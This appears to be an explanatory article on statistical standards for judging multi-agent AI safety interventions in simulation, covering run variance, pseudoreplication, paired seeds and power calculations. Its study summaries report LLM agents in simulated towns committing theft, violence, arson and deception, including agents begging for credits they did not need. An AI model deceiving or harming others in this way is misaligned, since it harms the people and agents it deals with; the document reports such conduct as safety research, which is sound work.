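# Statistical standards for claims that multi-agent safety interventions work in simulation

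## What it means to say that a safety intervention works in simulation

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several smaller decision-making programs, called agents, act in a shared environment, such as a market, a supply chain or a town, and affect each other's results. At each step, every agent receives some information about its surroundings and chooses an action, and the simulation computes the combined effect of those actions. AI safety researchers build these simulations because some harms require more than one agent, such as collusion over prices or the exhaustion of a common resource. They also use them to test remedies, called interventions, which can be a rule, a filter, a fine, an instruction in a prompt or a change in how the agents learn. Papers often conclude that an intervention works, but this claim is harder to interpret than it looks.

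### The agents, and why runs differ

Most current work uses one of two kinds of agent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn at once by trial and error. Each agent has a policy, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. The environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make highly rewarded actions more likely. This repeats for thousands or millions of steps. Because the other agents are also learning, an action that brought high reward early in training may not do so later, and populations trained under the same rules can end up behaving very differently.

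Agents built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, need no training inside the simulation. The model receives a text with the rules, the agent's situation and some recent history. It then produces a message to another agent or a request to use a tool, such as one to order 18 units of stock, and the simulation program carries out the request or refuses it. Other studies use agents that follow a script or an equation that the researchers wrote. These agents need little computing power, but they can respond to an intervention only in ways that somebody programmed.

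Two runs of the same simulation usually produce different outcomes. In MARL, the randomness comes from the initial values of the networks, the random actions agents take to explore, and random events in the environment. An early chance event can change what every other agent learns. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), which uses a multi-agent economic simulation, describes substantial variance between runs that makes comparisons unstable, while rising computing costs push researchers towards fewer runs. LLM agents add another source of randomness because the model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

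Two runs of the same simulation can give very different results. In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) gave four LLM agents one company each in a supply chain and measured how much swings in customer demand grew on their way up the chain. For each company, Amar divided the variance of its orders by the variance of customer demand. Amar then replayed games with the same model, prompts, settings and demand figures. In one of them, the supplier's ratio was 8.0 the first time and 134.2 the second, with no technical failure either time. Some games included a fire at the supplier's plant. In the second round of games, the factory's ratio was about six times as high with the fire as without it. In the first round, the fire hardly changed the ratio, though some calls to the model had failed in that round's games without a fire. Replays can differ this much because small differences in early orders grow as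 they pass from company to company.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose that eight LLM agents trade second-hand goods in a simulated market for 100 rounds. The harm is false description, which occurs when a seller says an item works but the program running the market lists it as broken. The intervention is that the program checks one sale in four and fines the seller if the description was false.

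A run is one complete execution of the 100 rounds. If the agents learn, the run also includes their training. Each run starts from a seed, a number that initializes a random number generator and so fixes the random choices the generator controls. Here, the seed fixes which goods each agent owns at the beginning, but not what the language model will write. The market with the fine is one condition. The market without it is another, and serves as the baseline with which the researchers compare the intervention.

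They carry out ten runs, each with its own seed. The five baseline runs end with 12, 18, 9, 21 and 15 false descriptions, and the five runs with the fine end with 8, 13, 7, 14 and 8. The averages are 15 and 10, so the effect size is five false descriptions per run, or a third of the baseline. Cohen's d is another measure of effect size, which divides this difference by the standard deviation between runs, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average of its own condition. The standard deviation is about 4.1, so d is about 1.2.

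The difference of five comes from these ten runs, and another ten would give a different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, commonly 95%. For two groups of five runs, the standard 95% interval is 5 ± 2.31 × 4.06 × √(1/5 + 1/5), or about −1 to 11. The results are therefore compatible with the fine preventing eleven false descriptions per run, having no effect, or slightly increasing the number.

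The configuration is made up of the market's remaining features: the number of agents, the model behind them, the prices, and the language of the prompts. A new seed repeats the experiment without changing any of these. In many simulators, however, the seed also determines the map, so a new seed can change the configuration too. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of self-improving agents in the video game Minecraft, avoids this by using separate seeds for the world and the agents. The world seed is always 31, so every condition has the same starting place and nearby resources. Only the agent seed varies, across five values, so the estimates describe how much agents differ in that one world.

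### The parts of the claim

The claim "the fine works" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know, including which harm the fine reduces. Sellers who stop lying about broken goods may start to collude on prices, and a count of false descriptions will not show the collusion.

The claim that an intervention works in simulation also doesn't specify how the harm was measured, and measurements can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agents' behaviour. In the first round of the supply-chain games, 22 of the 288 calls to one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, failed for technical reasons. The program treated each failure as an order of zero units and logged it as a broken rule. Amar points out that without a separate count of failed calls, these would have passed for decisions by the agents. An intervention that happened to shorten the model's answers could then have appeared to reduce violations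 only because fewer replies were cut off.

A claim that an intervention reduces harm needs to state the reduction in both absolute and relative terms, because a fall by a third can mean five fewer false descriptions in a run or one fewer in ten runs. It also needs some measure of the useful activity that remains, because a fine so heavy that nobody trades will stop all fraud in the market.

Whether an intervention works also depends on what it is compared with. The fine may improve on a market with no rules but do no better than a one-line warning in the prompt, which would be easier to implement. The result also comes from particular simulated worlds and may not hold in others. For example, eight agents running on one model may respond to a fine that twenty agents running on another model ignore.

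With these parts included, the claim is longer and more modest. In a simulated market of eight agents on one named model, random checks with a fine lowered false descriptions from 15 to 10 per run, compared with no enforcement. False descriptions were counted against the program's own list. There were five runs per condition, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was −1 to 11. Writing the claim out in full lets a reader disagree with specific parts of it.

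### Claims about runs, simulators and deployment

The same numbers can support claims of very different scope. The five baseline runs contained 75 false descriptions, and the five runs with the fine contained 50. This claim is only about those ten runs, and anyone with the logs can check it.

A claim about the simulator goes further, because it concerns the average over all the runs the program could produce under each condition, including the many that nobody will carry out. Confidence intervals are meant to support this step, but they account only for what the experiment allowed to vary. If every run used the same model and map, the interval applies only to that model on that map. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), a study of how the opinions of LLM agents converge, is unusually careful about this limit. It covers all 36 combinations of three models, four topics and three seeds. Because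 combinations with the same seed share populations and networks, the paper limits its tests to "consistency across this grid, not generalization".

A claim about deployment concerns agents that act for real people and companies. More simulation runs cannot establish such a claim, because they only add to what is known about the simulator. The claim also needs some reason to think that the simulator resembles the place where the agents will work, and comparing simulated and real records may provide one. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated Reddit-like forum, with identical parameters and different seeds, to 30 separate 30-day periods from a real forum, Voat, on activity, networks, toxicity and repeated interactions. A good match on those measures would make the simulator more credible as a model of the forum, though an intervention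 could still affect the real users differently.

### Four studies from 2026

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town with more than 40 places, 120 tools, and unenforced rules against theft, violence, arson and deception. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five 15-day simulations of the town, each with ten LLM agents. Four worlds ran on a single model each and the fifth on a mixture, while roles, rules and starting conditions stayed the same. All ten agents in the Claude world survived, with no punches, thefts or arson. The Grok agents were violent and all died within four days. All ten Gemini agents survived, but crimes accumulated until the end. The GPT-5-mini agents died out with little violence, and three agents survived in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues' main claim is that identical starts led to radically different societies, and that an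 agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Grok agents broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed world. The study compares models and tests no safety measure. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times but report one representative run of each, which is too few to rank models, and they disclaim any statistical ranking. Fortune nevertheless called Claude "the safest" in the headline of Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. The Claude world was the worst for deception, with 18 verified cases, nearly all by agents who begged for credits while they still had some.

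In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested the effect of enforcing rules in the most violent of these worlds. The original engine is not public, so they rebuilt the town from the released prompts, profiles and logs as CoordX World, with 39 tools, ten agents on a newer Grok model and runs of two or three simulated days. In some conditions the program refused every attempt to use a crime tool. In others the crime went ahead, a victim or witness could report it, and a proven report brought a sanction. Proof depended either on chance, at rates from Australian crime statistics, or on a signed record of every action. They registered their hypotheses in advance and carried out 79 main runs, with three or five planned per condition. In the 18 runs where their own protocol, CoordX, refused crimes, it blocked 341 attempts and no crime took place. They describe this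 prevention as working by construction. In the second of their four studies, five runs without enforcement had 191 crimes in total, against 267 and 260 in the two sanction conditions. One agent, whose profile includes a call for conflict, committed 90% of that study's crimes. In a further test, 71 crimes got through when the operator of a central platform cheated, and none got through when each organisation checked the record for itself. They conclude that sanctions could not replace refusal, and that refusal is safest where every party can verify it. They declare an interest, because two of them designed the protocol and all three designed the system of rules that it applies.

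*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) introduces SWARM, a simulated economy of mostly scripted agents, including honest, opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial ones. SWARM scores each interaction from signals such as task progress and rework, then converts the score v into a probability that the interaction was beneficial, p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). Toxicity is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accepted. The interventions include a transaction tax, random audits and a circuit breaker that freezes an agent whose toxicity passes a threshold. Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with five seeds each, varying the rules and the mix of five to ten agents. Their headline claim is that strict governance cut welfare by 40%, from 181.38 to 108.50, and left toxicity at 0.300. In a separate series, they charged agents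 for a growing share of the harm those agents caused, and welfare fell from +262 to −67 while toxicity stayed at 0.315. They attribute the fall in welfare to the agents' inability to adapt, and report that an adaptive rule for accepting interactions reduced toxicity by 34% in a companion experiment.

*LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) tests a way to limit manipulation in a simulated network of 80 agents, a few of which are highly connected hubs. Equations govern the agents' behaviour, and an agent's chance of cooperating rises with its own disposition and its exposure to influence. The LLM only writes influence policies. Every ten steps it writes one, the researchers add others, many of which deliberately break the rules, and a selection procedure picks one of the six. Without constraints, the procedure picks the policy that is expected to produce the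 most cooperation. A plain filter removes policies that use fear, misleading or exaggerated claims, or excessive intensity, then picks the most intense one left. Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance (CMAG) applies the same filter but weighs cooperation against the risk of manipulation when choosing a policy. It also weakens the influence that reaches the agents and makes it fade faster. The Ethical Cooperation Score used to compare the three methods multiplies cooperation, autonomy, integrity and fairness, each between 0 and 1. Autonomy falls as exposure rises. In the run behind the headline result, CMAG scored 0.741, which is 14.9% above the unconstrained procedure (0.645) and 1.1% above the plain filter (0.733), although cooperation itself was lower than without constraints (0.770 against 0.873). De Curtò and de Zarzà conclude that cooperation is not desirable in itself and that systems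 of this kind need such constraints. When they repeated the experiment with five seeds, the average scores were 0.737 for CMAG, 0.726 for the plain filter and 0.650 without constraints.

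## Where variation between runs comes from and what counts as one observation

Repeating an experiment with new seeds, as de Curtò and de Zarzà did, shows how much the results vary but not why. With LLM agents, much of the randomness is outside the seed's control. It comes from the servers that run the model and sometimes from a second model that scores the outcome. The source of the randomness determines which parts of an experiment researchers have to repeat and how many independent observations they end up with.

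### Training and the environment

In MARL, the networks' random starting values and the agents' random exploration can lead a whole population to settle into a different pattern of behaviour. Results vary a good deal even with a single learner. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five, whose average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separated the groups, was 0.0016. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) had already reported this split, along with one for a second robot, Hopper, where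 the gap was not significant (p = 0.18).

If the second group had trained with a safety penalty, the difference would have looked like an effect of the penalty. The experiment doesn't show how often five runs mislead, though, because it covers only one split per robot, and even a correct test at the usual 5% threshold will flag about one split in twenty when nothing differs. The p-value is also an average of tests across all of training, which is not a standard way to compare ten runs. Searching for the best seed is a more direct way to go wrong, and Islam and colleagues note that some published code includes a routine that does this.

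The environment adds its own randomness, such as in the order in which agents act or the goods they start with. When agents use real tools, results also depend on network connections and outside services. For example, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) counted every query that ran past 120 seconds as wrong, so a slow connection could lower a model's score.

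### The language model and its server

An LLM generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token. Setting the temperature to 0 should therefore make an agent respond identically to the same input, but some models don't allow it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which LLMs took a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's interface returns an error when a request sets the temperature of a reasoning model.

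Even where the setting does work, the output can change from one request to the next, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even if the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, the same request gets slightly different numbers each time because other people's requests share the server.

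At temperature 0, these tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they have a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the second-hand market, a seller that is about equally likely to say "works" or "broken" is therefore more affected by server noise than one that clearly favors either answer.

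Providers may also put a new model version behind an old name without telling anyone, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), though OpenAI offers a system fingerprint to help users notice. If all the baseline runs happen one week and all the intervention runs the next, an update in between will look like an effect of the intervention. Something similar happened in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), which discloses that its DeepSeek agents ran under one model name in the condition with conversation and under another in the condition without it. Alternating the conditions from run to run would spread the effects of an update over both.

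Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much variation all this produces. They tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems whose solutions automated tests can check. They ran three models with two sets of tools at two temperatures, and repeated each of these 12 setups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. At temperature 0, one model's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature 0 than at the recommended temperature, though ten runs are too few to show that it was really higher.

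Multi-agent simulations will probably vary more than this. A coding run averages over 500 problems, so lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out, whereas a run of the second-hand market produces a single history, with nothing to average over. Luck is much more visible on single coding problems. With five attempts at each, the agent DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result on over a third of them varied between attempts.

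### The scoring model

A program can count blocked actions or empty accounts, but it can't easily tell whether a message is deceptive. Researchers often use another LLM to make such judgements, which adds another source of variation. Scoring the same transcript several times will show whether the LLM's verdicts vary, but only a comparison with human judgements will reveal a mistake it makes every time. Mustahsan and colleagues used an LLM judge without checking its consistency, though they expected any inconsistency to matter little.

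*Redundancy Is Not Independence*, the study of converging opinions, checks its scoring model against human labels. The model, which always takes the most probable token, placed each agent's text on a seven-point scale from strongly against to strongly for. On 1,473 texts, its label matched a human annotator's in 61.8% of cases and was at most one step away in 92.5%. Most of its errors were towards the extremes. One of the paper's conclusions depended on the measure used. Opinions as scored by the model ended up significantly less varied when every agent read every other than in a sparser network (p = 0.022), but the difference was not significant for the positions that the agents declared themselves (p = 0.11). The main finding held under both measures, with agents in a group ending with less varied opinions than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons.

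### How interaction amplifies small differences

A small early difference between runs can change the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues twice gave the same model, at temperature 0, the task of adding a function to web software. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then the model planned to search for the relevant component in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, made its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

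When several agents interact, each one's text becomes part of the others' prompts, so a difference in one agent's text can spread through the group and back to that agent. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, 25 agents discussed a contested political question for ten rounds, starting with 12 on each side and one neutral. In 53 of the 108 runs without a countermeasure, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side.

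The paper also sorts the final states into five classes, from complete consensus to lasting diversity. The three seeds led to the same class in only 8 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. We can't attribute all of this variation to amplified noise, because a new seed also gave the agents different starting positions and, in two of the three networks, different connections.

### The run as the unit of analysis

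Agents in the same run have read the same messages and lived through the same events, so their outcomes tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, when all 25 agents hold the same opinion, asking all of them reveals no more than asking one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, gives the example of a simulated computer network, where a million data packets from one run amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting such records as independent is called pseudoreplication.

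The guide's remedy is to find the level at which the experiment draws new random conditions and summarise each unit at that level with one number. For the second-hand market, the unit is the run and the number is the total number of false descriptions in that run.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), what counts as one observation depends on what the intervention changes. Suppose researchers add a penalty for theft during training, train one population of agents and then watch it for 1,000 test episodes. The episodes provide a lot of information about that population, but together they are only one observation of the penalty's effect, because a second training run could produce a population that behaves differently. If the researchers instead add a filter to an already trained population, separate episodes can serve as independent observations, but only for a claim about that population.

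### Variance between and within runs

How much the agents in a run add depends on how similar they are. Let Y<sub>ij</sub> be the harm done by agent j in run i. It has three parts:

Y<sub>ij</sub> = μ + u<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here μ is the overall average, u<sub>i</sub> is the amount by which run i as a whole differs from it, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the amount by which the agent differs from the average of its run. Call the variance of the run part σ<sub>b</sub>² (between runs) and that of the agent part σ<sub>w</sub>² (within runs). The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between runs:

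ρ = σ<sub>b</sub>² / (σ<sub>b</sub>² + σ<sub>w</sub>²)

If ρ is 0, agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and if it is 1, all agents in the same run are identical.

For k runs with m agents each, the variance of the overall average is σ<sub>b</sub>²/k + σ<sub>w</sub>²/(km). Writing σ² for the total variance, this equals

(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that km independent agents would give. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger the actual variance is. Dividing the number of agent records by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent records.

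Five runs of 10 agents produce 50 records. If the correlation between records from the same run is ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 50 records carry as much information as about 13.5 independent ones. If ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, and they carry as much as about 6. A confidence interval that treats all 50 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √3.7 ≈ 1.9 when ρ = 0.3 and √8.2 ≈ 2.9 when ρ = 0.8.

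| Runs × agents | Agent records | Worth with ρ = 0.3 | Worth with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10 | 50 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
| 5 × 100 | 500 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 27.0 | 12.2 |

Doubling the number of runs doubles the effective sample size, but using ten times as many agents per run barely increases it. The effective sample size can never exceed k/ρ, where k is the number of runs and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for agents in the same run. With five runs and ρ = 0.3, the limit is 16.7 independent observations.

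Zheng and colleagues, for example, placed eight copies of one model in each run, identical except for a private briefing, and let them discuss a budget for 30 rounds or not at all. Each copy filled in an unrelated ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. In one scenario, they compared five runs with a briefing and no discussion to three runs with neither. Treating the 64 agents as independent observations gave p = 0.014 for the difference in how far the answers shifted, while treating the eight runs as the observations gave p = 0.125. In the main comparison, between briefed agents with and without discussion, discussion made the answers shift more, and the difference was significant by either count, with p below 10<sup>−7</sup> by agents and 0.0008 by runs.

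The paper's estimates of the intraclass correlation don't fit its title very well, though. In the two scenarios, ρ was −0.079 and 0.034 with discussion, against 0.129 and 0.043 without it. (An estimate can fall slightly below zero by chance when the true value is small.) Discussion changed the agents' answers, but on this measure agents who had talked to each other were no more alike than agents who had not. These estimates don't show that counting each agent as an independent observation is safe, since each rests on only five or eight runs, and even a ρ of 0.129 reduces 40 agents to the equivalent of 21 independent ones.

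The same arithmetic applies when the groups are repeated attempts at the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues asked models each question 64 times, using 165 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 50 from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. ρ ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. On the 53 easiest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered 22.7% of 3,392 attempts correctly. A standard error formula in the paper treats all attempts as independent and would give a 95% interval of ±1.4 points, but the paper's results report ±8.7 points. With ρ = 0.561, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.561 ≈ 36, which accounts for nearly all of the gap, so the wider interval is more trustworthy than the one from the formula.

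A model can have a higher ρ than another even when its results vary more between attempts at the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as desirable because they take it to mean that a model gives consistent results on each question. On the hardest GAIA questions, ρ was 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, and they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply a variance within questions of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ρ was higher because it did well on some questions and badly on others, whereas GPT-4o failed almost all of them. Reporting the variances within and between questions alongside ρ avoids this confusion.

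They also calculate how to divide a fixed number of answers between questions and repeats. If the variance between questions is five times the variance within them, asking 100 questions 4 times gives a standard error 68% lower than asking 10 questions 40 times. For simulations, this favors more runs over larger ones. But the number of agents is part of the configuration, so researchers who reduce it to make room for more runs are studying a different system.

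### Two common mistakes

The first mistake is to use the number of agents, messages or time steps as the sample size, because even a perfect estimate of a run's average describes only that run. Zheng and colleagues find this mistake in work with OASIS, a social media simulator, where researchers calculated intervals over the posts and comments of a single simulated process. The mistake is especially tempting with time steps because a run has so many of them. If the value at each step has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically as steps get further apart, 100 steps provide about as much information about the run's average as five independent steps would.

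It is also a mistake to present variation over time as if it were variation between runs. In one run, for example, sellers in the second-hand market might settle on a price of 10, which then moves up and down by 0.2. In the next run, they might settle on 16, with the same small movements. A graph of the first run with a band of ±0.2 looks precise, but it doesn't show that the price could have been 16. The band can also overstate the variation between runs. If prices swing widely around the same average in every run, the band is wide even though a new run would give nearly the same average.

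*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) separates variation within a run from variation between runs. Three LLMs talk to each other for 200 rounds, with only three runs per condition. The analysis tracks changes within each run, then compares each pair of runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* runs its simulated forum 30 times, which was enough to calculate 99% confidence intervals across runs for every measure in the main comparison.

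### Using the same seeds in both conditions

Researchers can remove some of the variation from a comparison by running both conditions with the same seeds. Let X be the number of false descriptions without the fine and Y the number with it. Then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive if seeds that produce many false descriptions in one condition also tend to do so in the other. Suppose both standard deviations are 4. With unrelated seeds, the difference has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32. If shared seeds create a correlation of 0.8, the covariance is 12.8 and the variance drops to 32 − 2 × 12.8 = 6.4. Five pairs of runs with shared seeds then estimate the difference as precisely as 25 pairs with unrelated seeds.

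This can work well when the simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same seed and rules always produce the same run. Both conditions begin with the same goods in the same hands, so a seed that produces many broken goods raises the count in both. But the benefit is easy to lose by accident. If the fine requires a random number to decide which sales to check, and the program takes all its random numbers from one sequence, each check shifts every later draw in that condition by one place. The two runs then use different random numbers for the same events from the first check onwards. Using a separate generator for each purpose prevents this.

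A shared seed does much less when the agents depend on an outside model service. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, had no access to the providers' sampling seeds, so they do not claim that their outputs are exactly reproducible. They instead paired their conditions by task and calculated uncertainty over tasks rather than individual model calls. Such pairing helps only to the extent that the shared inputs determine the outcome. In Amar's supply-chain games, replays with the same demand figures could turn out very differently, so those figures can't have determined much of the outcome.

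If the covariance is close to zero, pairing makes the interval wider. An analysis of five pairs estimates the variance from only five differences, so the multiplier for a 95% interval rises by about a fifth, from 2.31 to 2.78. A negative covariance widens the interval further. Researchers can calculate the correlation from their own pairs, but with five pairs the estimate is very rough, and choosing the analysis that gives the narrower interval after seeing the data would bias the result.

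People who run a model on their own machines can get closer to a deterministic simulator. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that gives repeatable output and accepts a seed for each request, even above temperature 0. It makes the model about 34% slower on average. Anyone could then replay a run exactly to check the results. Paired runs can still diverge after the first changed token, as the coding runs did, because the intervention changes what the agents read.

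Another option is to start every condition from the same saved text. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, the agents wrote their first round once for each combination of model, topic and seed, and every condition continued from that text, so all conditions started with exactly the same spread of opinion, whatever the server did later. The paper uses this design to test three prompt-based methods for keeping opinions diverse, one of which has both a public and a private measure. Depending on the method and measure, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds in only 14 to 23 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. Even though the conditions shared a first round, the choice of seed usually mattered more than the intervention. The typical range across seeds was 0.14 to 0.20 on the paper's measure of variance, while the typical effect was 0.04 to 0.11.

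## How many runs a comparison needs

When the random seed affects the outcome more than the intervention does, a handful of runs can make the intervention look helpful or harmful by chance. Averaging over more runs reduces the influence of chance, and researchers can estimate how many they need before they start.

### The power calculation

Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose each condition has n independent runs, and outcomes vary between runs with the same standard deviation σ in both. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error, or typical error, of σ√(2/n). A true difference of δ is therefore

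δ / (σ√(2/n)) = d√(n/2)

standard errors away from zero, where d = δ/σ is Cohen's d.

A two-sided test at the usual 5% level reports a difference when the observed one is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the observed one below the threshold half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean in 20% of cases. Setting d√(n/2) equal to 1.96 + 0.84 and solving for n gives

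n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

This calculation treats σ as known. Researchers usually have to estimate it from the same few runs, so they use a t-test, which has a higher threshold for small samples. This adds about one run per condition, or two when n is very small.

| True effect (d) | Runs per condition, formula | Runs per condition, t-test | Power with five runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
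| 0.5 | 63 | 64 | 11% |
| 1 | 16 | 17 | 28% |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 79% |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the same formula to scores that vary between seeds by about 5 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per condition, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody runs a hundred seeds.

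In the second-hand market, the measured effect of the fine was about 1.2 standard deviations (d ≈ 1.2). If that is the true effect, an experiment with five runs per condition had a little under a 40% chance of reaching significance, and 12 runs per condition would have raised this to 80%. Aiersilan and Savitt used five seeds per scenario, and de Curtò and de Zarzà repeated their comparison with five seeds. Unless using the same seeds in each condition removes much of the variation, experiments of this size can reliably detect only effects of about two standard deviations or more.

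For paired runs, the formula becomes n = (1.96 + 0.84)²/d<sub>z</sub>², where d<sub>z</sub> is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The small-sample correction adds about two pairs. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which proposes a way to build social simulations with LLMs, used this method to plan its comparison, with matched configurations as the pairs. The smallest effect among its three measures was a d<sub>z</sub> of about 0.90. Testing three measures raises the chance of a false positive, so the paper divided the 5% threshold by three, which brought the number of configurations needed to 16. With a single measure, 12 would have been enough.

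### Why a small pilot misleads

Researchers often take the formula's value for d from a pilot of three to five runs per condition, which estimates both parts of d badly. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured in five runs, and from 0.5 to 6.3 times the value measured in three. Since n grows with the square of the standard deviation, a study based on a five-run pilot might need eight times as many runs as planned.

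The difference between the averages is just as uncertain. If we treat the ten market runs as a pilot, they are compatible with any effect size (d) from about −0.2 to 2.6. Four runs per condition would be enough if d were 2.6, but no practical number would be enough if it were close to zero.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give an example with a true standard deviation of 1 and an effect of 0.9. A one-sided test needs 17 runs per condition to reach 80% power. If the pilot puts both standard deviations at 0.6, the same calculation gives only 7. About one in six five-run samples has a standard deviation that low. Colas et al. recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and then more runs than the power calculation gives.

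It is safer to base the difference on what would matter in practice and use the pilot only to estimate the standard deviation. If the fine is worth imposing only when it prevents at least three false descriptions per run, then d is 3/4.06 ≈ 0.74 and each condition needs 30 runs. Missing a real effect may also be worse than usual for a safety measure, for example when the question is whether the fine increases collusion. At d = 1, raising the power to 90% increases the runs needed per condition from 17 to about 22.

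### Exaggerated and false results

Low power also inflates the effects that reach significance. With five runs per condition, the observed d must be at least 1.46 to be significant in a t-test. If the true d is 1, every significant result overstates it by at least 46%, and if the true d is 0.5, the observed value is at least 2.9 times too large. The minimum observed d is 2.27 with three runs per condition and 0.70 with 17. When journals and company blogs mainly report significant results, readers see the exaggerated estimates, and researchers who plan a follow-up study around them will use too few runs.

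Low power also raises the share of significant results that are false. Suppose half of all tested interventions have an effect of d = 1 and the other half have no effect. With five runs per condition, 28% of the effective interventions and 5% of the ineffective ones reach significance, so 15% of the significant results are false. If only one intervention in ten works, that share rises to 61%. With 20 runs per condition, the shares of false results drop to 5% and 34%, respectively. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites simulations in which a result with p = 0.05 is wrong up to 26% of the time under sensible assumptions. It recommends plotting the difference between two algorithms directly, so that readers can see its size as well as its significance.

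### Error rates in reinforcement learning

Henderson and colleagues declined to recommend a specific number of runs after their split of ten identical runs, but they suggested power analysis as a guide. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer followed up on that suggestion. They ran the same program, a standard version of an algorithm called DDPG, in two groups of five seeds each on the HalfCheetah robot, and a t-test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.031).

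One study measured how often false positives occur by repeatedly drawing two random groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm. With five runs per group, the Welch t-test, which allows for unequal variances, gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, did so about 10% of the time. Five runs are too few to represent the full range of outcomes, so resampling them makes the results look more certain than they are.

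In their second example, they compared two ways of adding random exploration to DDPG. With five runs each, the average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the Welch test found no significant difference (p = 0.1). They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a difference that large, and that ten runs each would reduce this to 19%. When they used ten runs each, the test found a significant difference. Their calculation assumes a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would need about 13 runs each.

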